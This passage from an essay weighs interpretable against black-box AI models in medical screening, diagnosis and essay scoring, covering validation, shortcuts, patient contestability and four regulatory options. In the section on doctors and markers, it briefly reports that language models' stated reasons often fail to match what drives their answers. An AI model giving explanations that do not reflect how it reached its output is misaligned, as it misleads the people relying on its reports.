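London also draws a different lesson from the pneumonia models that rated asthma as protective. In London's view, the remedy is to restrict each model to the decisions researchers have tested it for, and nobody had tested these models for deciding which patients to send home.

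This is a good answer, but a trial of that use would put asthmatic patients at risk, while reading the model's curve for asthma harms nobody. Cinà and colleagues argue more generally that developers can use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial begins. Hospitals therefore don't have to choose between explanation and validation.

The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. Doctors can often expect a drug that worked in a trial to work in other hospitals, but a model may fail when it is moved to a new one. Grote describes a network for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists in development. In Thai clinics, poor lighting produced many images that it couldn't grade. Cinà and colleagues add that some medical tools already require more understanding from their users than others do. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, for example, because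 the operator has to know how the machines can go wrong.

Blackman and Veerapen reply that when a model fails in a new place, the problem is its training data, and developers can reveal that problem by documenting their work openly. They are right about the Thai clinics, where explaining the network's reasoning would not have fixed the poor lighting. Their reply is weaker for shortcuts that developers don't know about and so can't document.

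Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma proposed in 2021 that trust should depend on the process behind a model. As Grote summarises it, they look for validation, checks that the results hold up when conditions vary, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert knowledge. The history has to include failures, since wide use alone would have counted in favour of Epic's first sepsis model.

Grote thinks these conditions address the right issues but are too vague to apply. They set no minimum accuracy, and the formal definition requires only that a reliable model be more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a model slightly better than a poor one would meet it.

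### Doctors and markers are opaque too

Blackman and Veerapen suspect that hospitals apply a double standard if they demand more explanation from software than they accept in the rest of medicine. By one estimate they cite, up to two-thirds of patients never get a biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. About half of the recommendations in clinical guidelines rest on expert opinion alone, and experienced doctors respond to cues they can't describe.

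One answer is that people can ask a doctor questions, and a reply commits the doctor to the reasons given. The reply may still be poor evidence of what caused the decision, since people invent reasons afterwards too. A radiologist who recalls a patient because a mass has a ragged edge has to reconsider if a colleague shows that the patient moved during the scan. A marker who gives an essay zero because it lacks an introduction has to change the score if the student points to the introduction, and should treat the next student the same way. Language models can also answer questions, but deleting a fact that a model had cited usually left its answer unchanged, so its stated reasons put little constraint on its answers.

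This is mainly an argument for keeping an answerable person in charge, since a radiologist who uses a black box can still give her own reasons for a biopsy. It becomes an argument for interpretable models when the person has no reasons apart from the model's output. Doctors may be in that position when they use the Hypotension Prediction Index, whose forecasts have no straightforward physiological explanation.

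Scale also matters, because a scoring engine biased against dialect could apply that bias to millions of essays. A human marker with the same prejudice might mark a few hundred a year, and other markers won't all share it.

### Three more missed cases

Suppose a screening programme examines 10,000 people, 100 of whom are ill. A deep network with 93% sensitivity detects 93 of them, and an interpretable model detects 90. If both produce the same number of false alarms, choosing the interpretable model means missing three more cases.

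Rudin's rule would allow the network here because the interpretable model doesn't perform as well. Under a complete ban, inspection would have to prevent at least three missed cases for every 10,000 people screened to make up for that weaker performance.

It might do so by exposing a shortcut. Suppose either model may have learned a shortcut that fails at this hospital, in which case it catches only 60 cases. If staff always notice and fix the shortcut in the interpretable model, that model always catches 90, while the network catches 93 without a shortcut and 60 with one. The two models then catch the same number on average if the chance of a shortcut is 3 in 33, or about 9%. If staff notice only half of the shortcuts, the interpretable model is better only when that chance is above about 17%.

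The case for the network is stronger if the hospital first tests it on its own past patients. If testing reveals four out of five such shortcuts in time to fix them, the interpretable model is better only when the chance of a shortcut is above about 45%, even if staff never overlook one when they inspect the model. Inspection is therefore most useful for faults that tests can't detect, such as the asthma pattern, where the predictions agreed with the records.

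All this assumes someone knows the true figures. In a test with 100 ill people, chance could easily produce a gap of three. Researchers who tested the two models on separate groups would need about 1,350 ill people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size.

The effect of Rudin's rule therefore depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. If the seller has to prove that the network is better, many studies will be too small to show it, and the rule will work almost like a ban. If a critic has to prove that the interpretable model is equally good, the rule will seldom apply. Rudin puts the burden on the seller but doesn't say how close two models have to be to count as equal.

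### What patients ask

Patients may want information that neither Rudin's rule nor a trial would give them. In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) describe three concerns that can prompt a patient's questions. A patient who wants to be certain of a diagnosis needs to know how accurate the AI is and why the doctor followed its advice. A surprised patient wants to know why they have this disease and not the one a neighbour had with the same symptoms. A suspicious patient may ask who built the system, or whether it is biased against people like them.

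A list of influential features doesn't fully answer any of these questions. Ploug and Holm are wrong that most explanation methods describe a system only in general, since LIME and SHAP explain individual outputs, but their main point still holds. An interpretable model might help the surprised patient if the doctor can compare the evidence for both diseases, but it can't show who paid for the software.

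Ploug and Holm think suspicious patients often need a way to contest the result more than they need an explanation of it, and that this may include a right to a second opinion. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* lists the information that their idea of contestability requires: how the system uses personal data, its potential biases, its measured performance, and how much it contributed to the decision.

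A hospital could provide all of this for a black box. If a patient said that her record wrongly listed diabetes, the hospital could also correct the record and run the model again. It would have more trouble with a patient who accepts the facts but disputes how the model weighs them. For example, an asthmatic patient who asks why asthma lowered her risk score needs someone who can see that it did and explain why it shouldn't have.

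Blackman and Veerapen found no consensus on explainability in six years of publications, and no trend towards one. They conclude that the arguments about fairness and fundamental rights are convincing against black boxes that make decisions on their own, but not against those that advise a clinician. In their view, consent has never required patients to know how a treatment works, only its risks and benefits, and a doctor who relies on all the available evidence can justify a decision whether or not the software's output comes with an explanation.

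That conclusion relies heavily on the clinician, but in experiments, clinicians often followed wrong advice. Blackman and Veerapen mention such findings as a reason to doubt that explanations help doctors correct a model's errors. These findings also weaken their own safeguard, because a doctor who can't tell good advice from bad offers limited protection with or without an explanation.

### Does education differ?

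Rudin's examples come mainly from criminal justice and medicine, and her critics here write about medicine. Their arguments don't transfer neatly to schools.

A diagnosis can be useful without an explanation. If treatment cures a woman's cancer, it hardly matters to her health that nobody can say how the software found it. Students need more than a mark on a practice essay, because they are supposed to write a better one next time. A teacher might sensibly accept a less accurate scorer for practice work if its explanations were useful, especially since a wrong mark there does little damage. Accuracy matters more in a final exam, as it does in a diagnosis, because a wrong result can keep a student out of university, but a student who fails is also owed reasons that could support an appeal.

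Validation is weaker for essays than for scans. Researchers can check a reading of a scan against a biopsy, but they can usually check an essay's score only against another person's mark, which may share the scoring engine's bias. London's argument for relying on tests holds only if the outcome doesn't depend on the people whose judgments trained the model. Essay scoring rarely has such an outcome, which strengthens the case for scoring models that people can inspect.

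Other educational models predict an independent outcome. Knowledge tracing predicts a student's next answer, and Wisconsin's early-warning scores predicted graduation. Rudin's rule would be easier to apply to these models. It might rule out deep knowledge tracing for schools with moderate amounts of data, where simple models have done as well or better.

Publishing an essay scorer could also help students game it. Some people defend black boxes for this reason, since nobody can exploit a formula they can't see. Rudin replies that if people can game a model, its designers probably built it badly. Raising your credit score, for example, should require you to become more creditworthy. By that standard, an essay scorer that rewards length is badly designed, because padding doesn't improve an essay. But length and vocabulary are much easier to specify than the quality of an argument, so if a state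 published such a scorer, students might start padding their essays well before the state had a better one.

### Four possible rules

Lawmakers could ban black boxes for certain uses, require developers to try an interpretable model first, require validation, or give people a right to human review.

| Rule | Screening 10,000 people | An essay with an unexplained zero |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on black boxes | Three more missed cases, unless inspection prevents as many | The student can read the scoring rule, which may be a poor one |
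| Duty to try an interpretable model first | The hospital learns what the network gains and can weigh it | The state learns how much accuracy a readable scorer would lose |
| Duty to validate | Local tests reveal many shortcuts | The engine has to agree with human markers, including in any bias they share |
| Right to human review | Can help people with a false alarm, but rarely those with a missed illness | A second marker can correct the score |

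A ban on black-box models is the hardest rule to defend for scans, because it can reduce accuracy. Rudin's conditional version avoids that loss but still has drawbacks. She acknowledges that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that many organisations lack analysts with the necessary skills. She answers that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. Companies would also lose income from secret formulas, so she suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the finished model to the public.

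The duty to try an interpretable model first is close to Rudin's second, weaker proposal, which would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This requirement would not deny patients a better model, and buyers would learn how much accuracy the black box's extra complexity adds.

The obvious way around this duty is to compare the black-box model with a weak interpretable one. Deep knowledge tracing, for example, far outperformed basic item response theory but only matched extended Bayesian knowledge tracing on average. Rudin expects fear of criticism to deter companies from making unfair comparisons. That works only if outsiders can test their own models on the same data, which privacy rules often prevent for patient records.

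Both Ghassemi and colleagues and Babic and colleagues want a duty to validate, but the law would have to specify what developers must prove. An editorial, *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, points out that accurate predictions, faithful explanations, users' understanding and benefit to patients each need separate evidence. If the law required only "validation", a company could comply by reporting a good AUC on old records.

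A right to human review helps only people who know that something may be wrong. A student who gets a zero knows this, but a woman whose cancer the software missed gets a reassuring letter and has no reason to appeal. The right can also be weak. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal analysis, distinguishes asking for a person to step in from contesting the decision. European law also lets patients express their views about an automated decision without obliging anyone to act on them. Review is more useful if the reviewer judges the case before seeing the model's answer and has the power to change the result.

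These rules can be combined, and different uses may need different ones. Babic and colleagues, who oppose requiring explanations in general, make an exception for decisions about who gets a scarce resource. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and uses predicted kidney damage to choose among patients, they would have it use an interpretable model even if that model is somewhat less accurate, because patients are entitled to a fair procedure with criteria set in advance. This goes further than Rudin's rule, which never requires a less accurate model. By the same reasoning, a university that uses a model to allocate places should prefer criteria that applicants can read before they apply, even if a deep network would predict their grades slightly better.
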